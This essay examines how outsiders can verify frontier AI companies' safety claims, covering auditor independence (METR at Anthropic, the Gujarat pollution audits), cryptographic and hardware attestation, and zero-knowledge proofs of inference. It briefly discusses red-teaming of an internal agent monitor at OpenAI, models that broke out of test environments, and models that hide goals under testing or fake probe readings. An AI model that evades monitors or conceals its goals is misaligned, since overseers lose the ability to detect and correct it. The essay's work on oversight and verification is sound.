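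Anthropic's February argument was inadequate whatever its competitors' private files contain, so the selection effect doesn't excuse the errors METR found. But those errors don't show whether Anthropic is more or less careful than Google, Meta or OpenAI. That comparison would require the same reviewers to check each company's public reports against its private evidence, with the same rights to publish what they found.

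## Can an outside auditor be independent of the company it audits?

Anthropic chose METR to review its risk reports, and could have chosen someone else or nobody. The best evidence on how this kind of choice affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on the firms that measured the factories' pollution.

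Since 1996 the state's High Court had required heavily polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. But auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Taking the readings properly cost more than that, so auditors presumably skipped some of them.

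To check the audit reports, Duflo and colleagues sent technical agencies to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Under the usual system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and attracted little attention. For particulates, a harmful air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, when 59% did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

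All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part in the experiment. A random half of them moved to a new system with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor picked at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Each reading had a 20% chance of an unannounced repeat measurement by a technical agency.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

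False reports of compliance fell from 29% of readings to about 6%. The plants also polluted less, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think the plants cut pollution because they expected honest numbers to reach the regulator, which kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The false reports therefore came from the arrangement more than from a few dishonest firms. Outsiders should likewise ask who picked an AI company's evaluators and who can dismiss them, even if the evaluators are honest. The size of the effect is a poor guide to AI, though, because Gujarat's auditors were selling cheap reports in a market where everyone knew the reports were unreliable. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply elsewhere.

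### Five clients and a handful of auditors

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. Knowing the effect of each change would be useful because some of the changes would be hard to copy in an industry with perhaps five large clients and very few qualified auditors.

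Pooled payment is the easiest measure to copy. Each company could pay a fixed amount into a fund every year, and someone other than the companies could pay the auditors from it. This works as well for five companies as for 473.

Randomly assigning auditors to AI companies would help less than it did in Gujarat. Suppose only three teams are capable of auditing five companies. A lottery would still stop a company from replacing its auditor to get a more favorable report, which Duflo and colleagues think may be one way the reform worked. But every team would deal with every company again within a few years, and its staff might hope to work at one of them. A lottery could also send biologists to inspect computer security, so the organizers would need a separate draw for each specialty.

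Repeat checks work better when an auditor does many audits. A team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants. If it falsified one reading at each, and each reading had a 20% chance of being measured again, the team would have about a 96% chance of facing at least one check. An AI auditor with one client and one report a year would have only a 20% chance. Whoever supervises AI audits should therefore repeat part of every audit rather than the whole of one audit in five.

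Auditors can be paid for accuracy only if there is a right answer to compare their findings with. A second team can rerun a test or regrade its answers, but it can't check in the same way whether a model would try to escape human control. This is part of why Cotra worries that talk of verifying and auditing is "putting the cart before the horse". If auditors' pay depended on agreeing with a second team about whether a model would try to escape, they would have a reason to guess what the other team would say.

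### What accountants and rating agencies were selling

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting services and earned more from those than from the audit. An honest but damaging audit opinion would have put both incomes at risk. The following year, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricted what else auditors could sell to the companies they audit, though companies still pay their own auditors. The Act also created a body that decides who may audit public companies and can investigate and fine auditors. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Duflo and colleagues note that this proposal failed.

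Credit ratings show how the prospect of future business can influence a judgement. Before the financial crisis of 2008, bond issuers usually paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by bond issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. An auditor's fee for one report may therefore be a poor measure of how much it stands to lose by being critical.

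### What an audit could cover

In "Frontier AI Auditing" (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose auditing whole companies as well as individual models. A model can do harm before its release, for example by damaging the company's own systems, and a safe model can become dangerous if someone steals it and removes its safeguards. Auditors would therefore examine the company's software, computing hardware and decision-making. They would look for risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction. For each risk, they would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

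An outside audit requires access to the model's internal workings, training records, information on how computing power is divided, records of decisions, and staff. A company has good reason to worry about sharing so much information. METR (2026) discloses in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but considers both incidents near misses. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

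Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the paper grades them on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditors do | What a reader can conclude | Feasible now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Examine mainly a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The claims about that system hold up if the company gave accurate information | Yes. This is the best of current practice |
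| AAL-2 | See more private material, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | The claims also fit the company's records and wider practices | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and assess the full range of systems, processes and risks | A large omission or false claim is unlikely to have escaped notice | No |
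| AAL-4 | Use methods designed to withstand deception | The company did not deceive the auditors about anything important | No |

Nobody can yet do the kind of audit a deeply suspicious reader would want. An AAL-1 audit can catch an honest mistake but offers little protection against a company that gives its auditors false records. METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research speed had some of the access AAL-2 requires, but it covered only one question.

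Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. If auditors approve a company's safeguards in March and the company releases a much more capable model in April, their report shouldn't reassure anyone about the new model.

The paper's rules for independence address several problems seen in accounting and credit ratings. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for the most lenient one. People moving between audit and industry jobs, in either direction, would have to wait before starting. The authors also call for an urgent search for ways to make auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the authors work for organizations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in a larger role for auditors.

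### The terms for evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members.

METR's researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data,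 legally privileged material and information about how it designs its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

These terms give Anthropic much less control than it has had over METR's other recent work:

| METR's work on Anthropic | What Anthropic could do to the text |
| --- | --- |
| Review of a section on misalignment, October 20 | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
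| Assessment of research speed, November 5 | Redact any non-public information |
| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, November 9 | Review and edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text |
| Embedded team's reports, under the October 15 terms | Redact only material in the agreed categories |

The dates could mislead readers, because the first three pieces of work began before Anthropic announced the new terms. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote in their October review that they expected different terms in future. METR's (2026) summary of the Mythos tests, which Anthropic printed in the model's system card, covers what METR's staff had observed by September 23 under an unpaid agreement. For now, readers have to check the terms for each document separately, because they can't tell from METR's name on it how much control the company had.

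The embedded team's first full report will test how narrow the redaction categories are. The forecasts that Anthropic kept out of METR's November assessment don't obviously fit any of the categories it gave as examples. If similar evidence is missing from the full report, the categories are broader than they sound.

METR takes no fee from Anthropic for this work, but Anthropic will directly fund another embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture will attack Anthropic's newest models to find their flaws, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

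The arrangement shares weaknesses with Enron's audits and with credit ratings, since Accenture has other business with the company it evaluates and could lose a great deal of future work. As a customer, Accenture also has a reason to want Claude to be reliable, but that reason is weaker for dangers that would mostly affect strangers. Anthropic said in its announcement that a pooled fund or the government should pay for the evaluation, and that it was paying because neither source of funding existed yet. In October it wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Whether Accenture meets that standard depends on how much its income and reputation come to depend on the partnership.

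OpenAI made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. METR's list of updates describes one exercise at OpenAI, published in October. One person from METR and another from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents for misbehavior. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. Such an exercise can show that a particular safeguard is weak, but three weeks is too short to see whether a company follows its policies when a deadline approaches.

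### Whether METR is too close to Anthropic

Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The commentator SE Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and there only as long as Anthropic wants it. Anthropic published its terms a month later, but they answer only part of this criticism.

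METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that the rules for financial auditors would force METR to withdraw from work on Anthropic. In the conflict-of-interest policy on its *About METR* page, METR replies that it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. Disclosure helps readers decide how much weight to give a report, but it doesn't make an auditor more willing to embarrass a friend. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be better than relying on METR's own assurance.

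The Gujarat reform changed auditors' financial incentives, so it is little help in judging how friendship with a client affects audits. Duflo and colleagues mention research by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Embedding evaluators in a company increases that risk, because they spend their days with the people they assess. But embedded evaluators also see far more than visitors would, so rotating evaluators through the company may be the best arrangement.

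METR has a stronger defense on money. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. But it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. Gyges points out that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and that METR's supply is worth millions of dollars. METR has to run the models to test them, but it also uses the tokens for its other research and engineering, so a company that cut off the supply could hurt more than one evaluation. A pooled fund could buy the tokens instead.

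Gyges also traces donations. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects an unspoken understanding that the money would reach METR but admits having no proof. METR raised commitments of about $71 million from many sources in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive losing this source. However, its stated rule on donations covers employees of AI companies but not their investors.

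Gyges's complaint about staffing is harder to answer. METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people can't watch everything at Anthropic. They could still check a few important claims well, as financial auditors check a sample of transactions, provided they choose which claims to check. METR's new funding could also pay for more staff, though few people in the industry have the right skills, and AI companies can pay them far more.

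An auditor's independence depends most on whether the company can end the arrangement. Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Anthropic has kept inviting METR back even though METR has published criticism of it since 2025. But in its reviews of Anthropic's arguments about sabotage and automated research, METR always agreed that the immediate risk was low. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would keep an evaluator that concluded a valuable model was too dangerous to release.

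METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it let companies withdraw silently and seldom pushed back on redactions, partly because it needed strong working relationships with them. In some cases it also left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't particularly relevant to its main assessment. Each of these choices can be defended, and METR stands by its conclusions. But together the choices support Gyges's view that an evaluator can adapt to the people who control its access, even if nobody threatens it.

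METR has also claimed a smaller role than the comparison with bank supervisors suggests. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said that it shouldn't be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude and didn't claim to provide meaningful oversight. Its work has become much deeper since then, but it still can't compel a company to do anything. Gyges's article makes a persuasive case that METR can't do a bank supervisor's job, but it doesn't show that METR's findings are unreliable. Several of those findings embarrassed Anthropic.

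Much of this criticism is possible only because Anthropic and METR published their terms and conflicts of interest, so it isn't evidence that evaluators elsewhere are more independent.

### An accord that leaves independence undefined

On September 29, 2026, the White House released an accord in which AI companies pledged to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in independent outside auditors or evaluators. An independent committee of each company's board would oversee the findings and the company's response to them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess the companies, what makes an assessor independent or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest.

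A company could say it had kept the pledge if it hired the firm that designed its safety controls, asked it to examine a single filter, and published the favorable result. So could a company that accepted an auditor picked by lottery and let it examine whatever it wanted. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and an independent review of the assessors' quality. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from these rules, but the gap she describes is real. Stanciuc similarly notes that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

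The companies have discussed a standards body that could fill the gap. Its value would depend on who controlled it, because if the companies defined independence, they could choose a definition that their present evaluators already meet. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final approval from the government. The threat of losing accreditation would be weak at first, because a regulator will hesitate to ban an auditor if only three teams can do the work. Training more auditors would therefore make the existing ones easier to discipline.

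A good definition also wouldn't give evaluators the access and resources they need. In an open letter, evaluators have complained that they lack both. An auditor with no ties to a company is of little use if it sees only what the public sees. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement with METR that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

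### A second team that the company did not choose

The Gujarat experiment could measure the auditors' honesty because someone else took the same readings. AI companies could allow a similar test. After a company's usual evaluator finished, an outside body would choose a second team and pay it from a pooled fund. The second team would see the same records, could request others, and would write down its conclusions before reading the first team's. Both teams would then publish their disagreements.

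Suppose both teams examine 40 specific claims, such as whether the company ran a test on the released model. If the first team wrongly approved claims as often as Gujarat's auditors did under the old system, the second team would find about 12 bad approvals. At the new system's rate, it would find about two. Even one repeat audit could reveal a difference that large. The direction of the errors would also be informative, because careless evaluators should make mistakes both for and against the company, while evaluators who want to please it should make most of them in its favor.

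Broad judgements, such as whether the overall risk is low, would be harder to compare across two audits, because competent and honest teams can disagree. If they disagreed often, readers would at least learn how much a published conclusion depends on who wrote it. A repeat audit tests the auditor's independence better than the company's honesty, because two teams could agree after the company gave them the same false records.

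Anthropic already works with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, but it chose all of them. It could let an outsider choose the next team without waiting for a law or a standards body. The amount of work is unlikely to be the obstacle, since METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took only about half a year of one person's time.

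## Proofs and hardware checks that do not rely on the company's word

False records can fool a second audit team as easily as the first. But cryptographers and chip makers have developed ways to make some records very hard to falsify, even for the company that keeps them, and the simplest of these costs almost nothing.

### Fingerprints that fix a claim in place

A cryptographic hash function turns any computer file, from a one-page test plan to a model's weights, into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different fingerprint. With a sound hash function, nobody can reconstruct the file from its fingerprint or find two files with the same fingerprint. For fingerprints of 256 bits, a common length, finding such a pair would take about 2^128 attempts, or about ten billion years for a billion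 computers each making a trillion attempts a second.

A company can therefore commit itself to a document without revealing it. Suppose it publishes the fingerprint of its plan for a bioweapons test, and the plan states the score that would stop the release. After the test, the company shows the plan to an auditor, who recomputes the fingerprint. If the company raised the threshold after seeing the model's result, the fingerprints won't match. Publishing the fingerprint of a model's weights on the day of the test likewise stops the company from later passing off a different model as the one it tested.

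The company has to hide short files more carefully. If the only secret is a whole-number threshold from 0 to 100, a rival can compute all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matches, so the company should add a long random string to the file before fingerprinting it. A company could also publish ten fingerprints for ten different thresholds and later reveal only the convenient one, so outsiders should insist on one fingerprint per test, in a public log that nobody can edit.

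A fingerprint proves only that a file hasn't changed. The plan in the file may still be bad, and the company may never have carried it out.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

A company won't usually give an auditor its model's weights, and an auditor doesn't want to give the company its test questions, because the company could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to run the test without either side seeing the other's files. It uses a trusted execution environment, an encrypted area of a processor meant to stop even the machine's owner from seeing or altering what happens inside.

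The audit works like this:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and on the program that will ask and grade them.
2. The sealed area starts up with software that anyone can inspect. The chip computes a fingerprint of this software and signs it with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. This signed statement is an attestation.
3. The company and the auditor check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the published software. Each then encrypts its own file so that only the sealed area can open it.
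4. The program runs the test and outputs one overall score.
5. The chip signs a statement linking the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model on a protected chip, the software there stops if the model's fingerprint doesn't match the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the score.

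Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, which they compressed to fit the available memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered multiple-choice exam questions, summarizing, and responses to toxic messages. The table gives speeds and costs in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

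| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Exam accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sealed area of an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no sealed area | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Graphics chip, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Sealing the test off roughly doubled the cost. Most of the remaining overhead came from using an ordinary processor, which was necessary because the Amazon system couldn't protect a graphics chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a graphics chip matches the processor without the sealed area, and its table implies about 48 times with it. Generating 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours in the sealed area, compared with 8 minutes on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect that using protected graphics chips would reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

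The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem for safety tests than the cost. The compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on the exam, partly because it also had less room for text. A company could prove that it had compressed the model honestly, but the full model might still give useful advice on making a pathogen even if the compressed one did not.

This kind of audit requires readers to trust the chip's maker instead of the AI company. Whoever controls the maker's signing keys could sign a false statement. Some AI companies, such as Google, design their own chips, and an attestation from a Google chip about a Google model would be only a little better than Google's word. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. But a flaw in any one of those systems could then leak the model or the questions.

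Protected chips also usually offer limited defense against sophisticated physical attempts to extract their secrets, the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI reports in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Nvidia explicitly excludes such attacks from what it promises its H100, a widely used AI chip, will stop, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. A bank using a cloud service may accept that risk because it mainly fears attacks over the internet, but in an AI audit, the party with the strongest reason to cheat may own the building where the chips are. FAR.AI suggests enclosures that prevent or at least record tampering, but says current protected systems are mostly impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

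### Which model answered?

Even a perfect audit of one model is little use if the company serves customers a different one. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Fable that it would secretly make the model's answers worse when a filter detected someone using it to develop frontier AI. It could do so by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations or slightly retraining it. After a public outcry, Anthropic switched to answering such requests openly with an older model. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organization Forethought, points out that a company could make similar changes for one political party, or even one person, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect. Other companies may do the same without disclosing it.

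A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model or relying on a chip maker. It works because checking a long calculation can take far less work than repeating it.

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a company claims that table A times table B equals table C, where each table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes a trillion multiplications of individual numbers. A checker can instead pick a random list of 10,000 numbers, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes only 300 million. If the checker draws each number in r from a million possibilities, the check has at most a one-in-a-million chance of missing an error in C.

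That checker still has to see A and B, which would include the company's secret weights. In a zero-knowledge proof, the company first publishes a fingerprint of the weights. It then encodes the whole calculation so that any error would almost certainly fail a few random checks. It reveals only the answers to those checks, masked so that they disclose nothing about the weights. A hash of the encoded calculation determines the checks, so the company can't choose easy ones.

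Until recently this was far too slow for large models. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best such methods were thousands of times slower than ordinary use. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. By May, Anthropic had publicly promised such a prototype, and it kept that promise.

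The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Preparing the fingerprint took about 39 minutes and would cover some 16 million requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). One H100 could then prove about 110 tokens a second when it handled 24 requests together. With a single request it managed only 17 tokens a second, so proving a full request of 1,024 tokens would take about a minute (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). The proof for such a request is 18.78 megabytes, thousands of times larger than the text, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds without seeing the weights.

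Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's batch speed, 1,000 tokens take nine seconds. But proving an answer still uses 72 to 94 times as much graphics-chip time as producing it, so the proof for an answer that costs one cent to generate would cost most of a dollar.

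FlashProve also can't yet handle requests longer than 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. An AI agent may read and write millions of tokens during one task, so FlashProve doesn't cover the kind of work in which models broke out of their test environments in 2026.

FlashProve's code is public, so outsiders can use it without trusting Anthropic's honesty, but somebody has to check the code. The team proved the system's main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, Lean proofs and working code all describe exactly the same system, and that people still have to read the Lean statements to check that they are the right ones to prove. No part of the program that generates proofs has been formally verified. A mistake there shouldn't make a sound checker accept a false claim, but it could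 leak the company's weights, so companies have their own reason to examine it.

FlashProve's speed is believable because its code is public. In August the start-up Attestable reported proving 53 tokens a second for a smaller model on much longer texts. Noze found nothing public that would let anyone repeat the measurement, and Attestable hadn't named its proof system, so outsiders couldn't check whether the proofs were sound.

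If FlashProve had covered Claude Fable, secretly retraining the model or adjusting its calculations should have made the proof fail. A hidden change to the prompt should also have shown up, provided the proof covered everything the model read. But a company could commit in advance to a package containing the normal model, the degraded one and the filter that switches between them. The proof would then be valid whichever model answered, so an outsider needs to know what the fingerprint covers.

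### Checking a sample

A company can prove a random sample of its answers rather than every one. Suppose 1% of its answers secretly come from a model other than the one it claims to use, and an outsider checks 300 at random. The chance that all 300 come from the claimed model is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the outsider has about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution.

| Share of answers from another model | Chance that 300 checks catch one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
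| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

A company can afford even expensive proofs if it proves only a sample of its answers. If a service answers a million requests a day and proves 100 of the answers, FlashProve's overhead would add less than 1% to its computing bill, and the outsider would have 300 checks after three days. Sampling works because the company can produce the proofs after it has sent the answers. It should publish a fingerprint of the day's full log before it learns which answers the outsider has picked. Otherwise it could behave honestly on those answers alone. The outsider has to count a refusal to prove an answer as a failure.

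Random checks are much less likely to catch the targeted changes that worry Forethought. If a company degraded its model for one customer in a million, an outsider would need about three million checks to have a 95% chance of noticing. The customer could notice sooner by asking for proofs of the answers they receive.

Methods that need less computation give up some of the certainty of a full proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the company commits to a record of the whole calculation, then reveals only randomly chosen parts. In tests on an image classifier and a small language model, this cut proof time from minutes to milliseconds. *TOPLOC* describes tiny fingerprints of a model's internal calculations that another provider can check with much less computation than the original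 answer required. That provider needs its own copy of the model, so the method suits open models better than secret ones.

Running the model again has the same drawback. An honest company's answer may also fail to match the second run exactly, because graphics chips can add the same numbers in a different order on different runs, and rounding then gives slightly different results. FAR.AI reports that researchers have built a prototype to get around this.

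### A service that outsiders can inspect

Apple already offers a service with software that outsiders can inspect. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. In passages quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple promised to publish every version of the software it runs on these servers, including the operating system, and said that users' devices would send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. Phones should therefore refuse to connect to a server if Apple secretly installed a version that copied users' questions, and researchers could find the copying if Apple put that version on the public list.

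Researchers look for flaws in the system, and Apple paid one of them $150,000 for reporting one, according to *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026). A phone can use an attestation to check which software a server is running, but that software can still contain mistakes.

Apple also uses ordinary auditors. In a report published by Apple (2026), the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined the company's controls over the system that sets up these servers. This work is necessary even with signatures, because someone has to make sure that only genuine machines get signing keys.

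Users also rely on more parties than before. *Apple Will Run Advanced AI Model on Nvidia GPUs via Google Cloud* (Richmond, 2026) reports that Apple confirmed in June 2026 that its most advanced cloud model would run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers. Users of that model depend on Apple, on Nvidia's hardware and on Google's care of that hardware.

Apple designed the service to protect users' privacy, and it has a commercial reason to do that well. A frontier AI company could use the same approach to prove which safety filters it runs, but it would have less to gain, because most of the people those filters protect aren't its customers.

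### Models that nobody put forward

All these checks apply only to a model the company chooses to present. A company could prove that its public model passed a test while a stronger, untested model ran elsewhere in the same data center. An unreleased model can escape or help build its successor, so the checks would not cover some of the largest risks.

To rule out a hidden model, a checker has to account for the chips that could run it. The workshop report describes sensors that measure a chip's power use, which roughly indicates whether the chip is training a model or serving customers. It also mentions a proposal by Mauricio Baker of RAND to have chips prove what is in their memory, or that they have erased it. A chip whose memory is full of random data supplied by the checker has no room for a secret model. But the company might still have rented other chips that the checker doesn't know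 about.

FAR.AI thinks outside measurements would be harder for a government to fake than attestations from chips in a data center it controls. The measurements are less precise and so reveal fewer secrets, which may make companies and governments more willing to allow them. Most of this work is at an early stage. Researchers are also trying to extend zero-knowledge proofs to show how much computing power went into training a model, which would help outsiders check whether companies comply with a limit on the size of training runs.

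### Can tests of behavior prove that a model is safe?

A chip can sign a true score from a test that doesn't measure danger. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that for some dangers no test of behavior would be good enough. Their argument has three steps:

1. Laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks certain properties, such as hidden goals or a tendency to escape control.
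2. Tests of behavior, including attacks by experts, record only what a model does during the test.
3. A model that hides a bad goal whenever someone tests it produces the same record as a model without one, so the record can't show that the goal is absent.

The third step is correct for a model that hides perfectly, since a clean test is then a neutral signal in Milgrom's sense. Real models may hide less well. Suppose a model with a hidden goal reveals it in 2% of test scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, 200 of them would expose the model about 98% of the time, and a clean record would be strong evidence against a hidden goal. They aren't fully independent, since a model that recognizes one scenario as a test will probably recognize similar ones. Passing behavioral tests therefore makes a hidden goal less likely but can't rule it out, and nobody knows how to measure the reduction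 well.

The first step is more open to dispute. Seth and Sankarapu compiled 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and compared the access each one's evidence seems to require with the access outside evaluators usually get. Each of the seven they examined most closely included at least one type of claim that evaluators lacked the access to check. Singapore's AI Verify program came closest to being fully checkable, because many of its claims concern things that tests can measure, such as bias. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI companies, did worst. It relies on companies' disclosures and incident reports, whereas an earlier bill, which was vetoed, would have required a third party to judge safety.

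But Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company may satisfy such a law with documents and its own assessment. In that case the law doesn't require proof that a hidden goal is absent, even if its wording encourages the public to think that someone has checked. Seth and Sankarapu also checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts, and they say their ratings depend partly on judgement. Their comparison supports the claim that outsiders lack access more strongly than the claim that lawmakers have asked for the impossible.

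Seth and Sankarapu propose looking inside the model as a remedy. A "linear probe" is a simple formula that uses the numbers inside a model as it works to estimate, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if one response in 1,000 were deceptive, more than 90% of the flagged responses would still be honest. A probe with that accuracy would be more useful for choosing which responses to investigate than for certifying a model.

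The proposal calls for a voluntary pilot. A company would make a specific claim, such as that its model refuses to give detailed help with bioweapons, and support it with three analyses: a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the model to see which ones cause the refusals, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would repeat each analysis inside a sealed area of a chip, using pass marks that neither side could lower, and publish the result, pass or fail. According to the proposal, the simpler analyses are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but the full set is not yet feasible for the largest models.

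Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that evidence from inside a model could be just as misleading as evidence from its behavior. A company could train a model to give reassuring probe readings without making it any safer. They reply that three different kinds of evidence would be harder to fake together, and that if the pilot fails, governments should ask companies to prove less. Their reply seems right, as long as one deceptive model can't fake all three.

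Another objection is that a company could assume the worst about its model and show that its monitoring and restrictions would still contain it. Seth and Sankarapu answer that such evidence is about the precautions, while legal questions are often about the model itself. The precautions may matter more to someone who might be harmed. They are also easier to check, because an outside team can attack a monitoring system and count how many attacks get through, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI.

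## Penalties for false statements, and protection for insiders who speak

No chip or proof can show that a company's engineers privately thought a model was dangerous, or that a manager left a bad result out of a report. To judge what a company says about such things, outsiders have to consider what it would lose if it were caught lying.

A penalty deters a company from lying if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains by lying. Suppose a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual worldwide sales would earn $100 million by falsely announcing that its model had passed a safety test, and has a 10% chance of being caught and fined. A fine of $1 million, the maximum for one violation in California, would have an expected cost of $100,000, far less than the gain. A fine of 3% of worldwide sales, the maximum in the European Union, would be $1.5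 billion. Its expected cost would be $150 million, which exceeds the gain.

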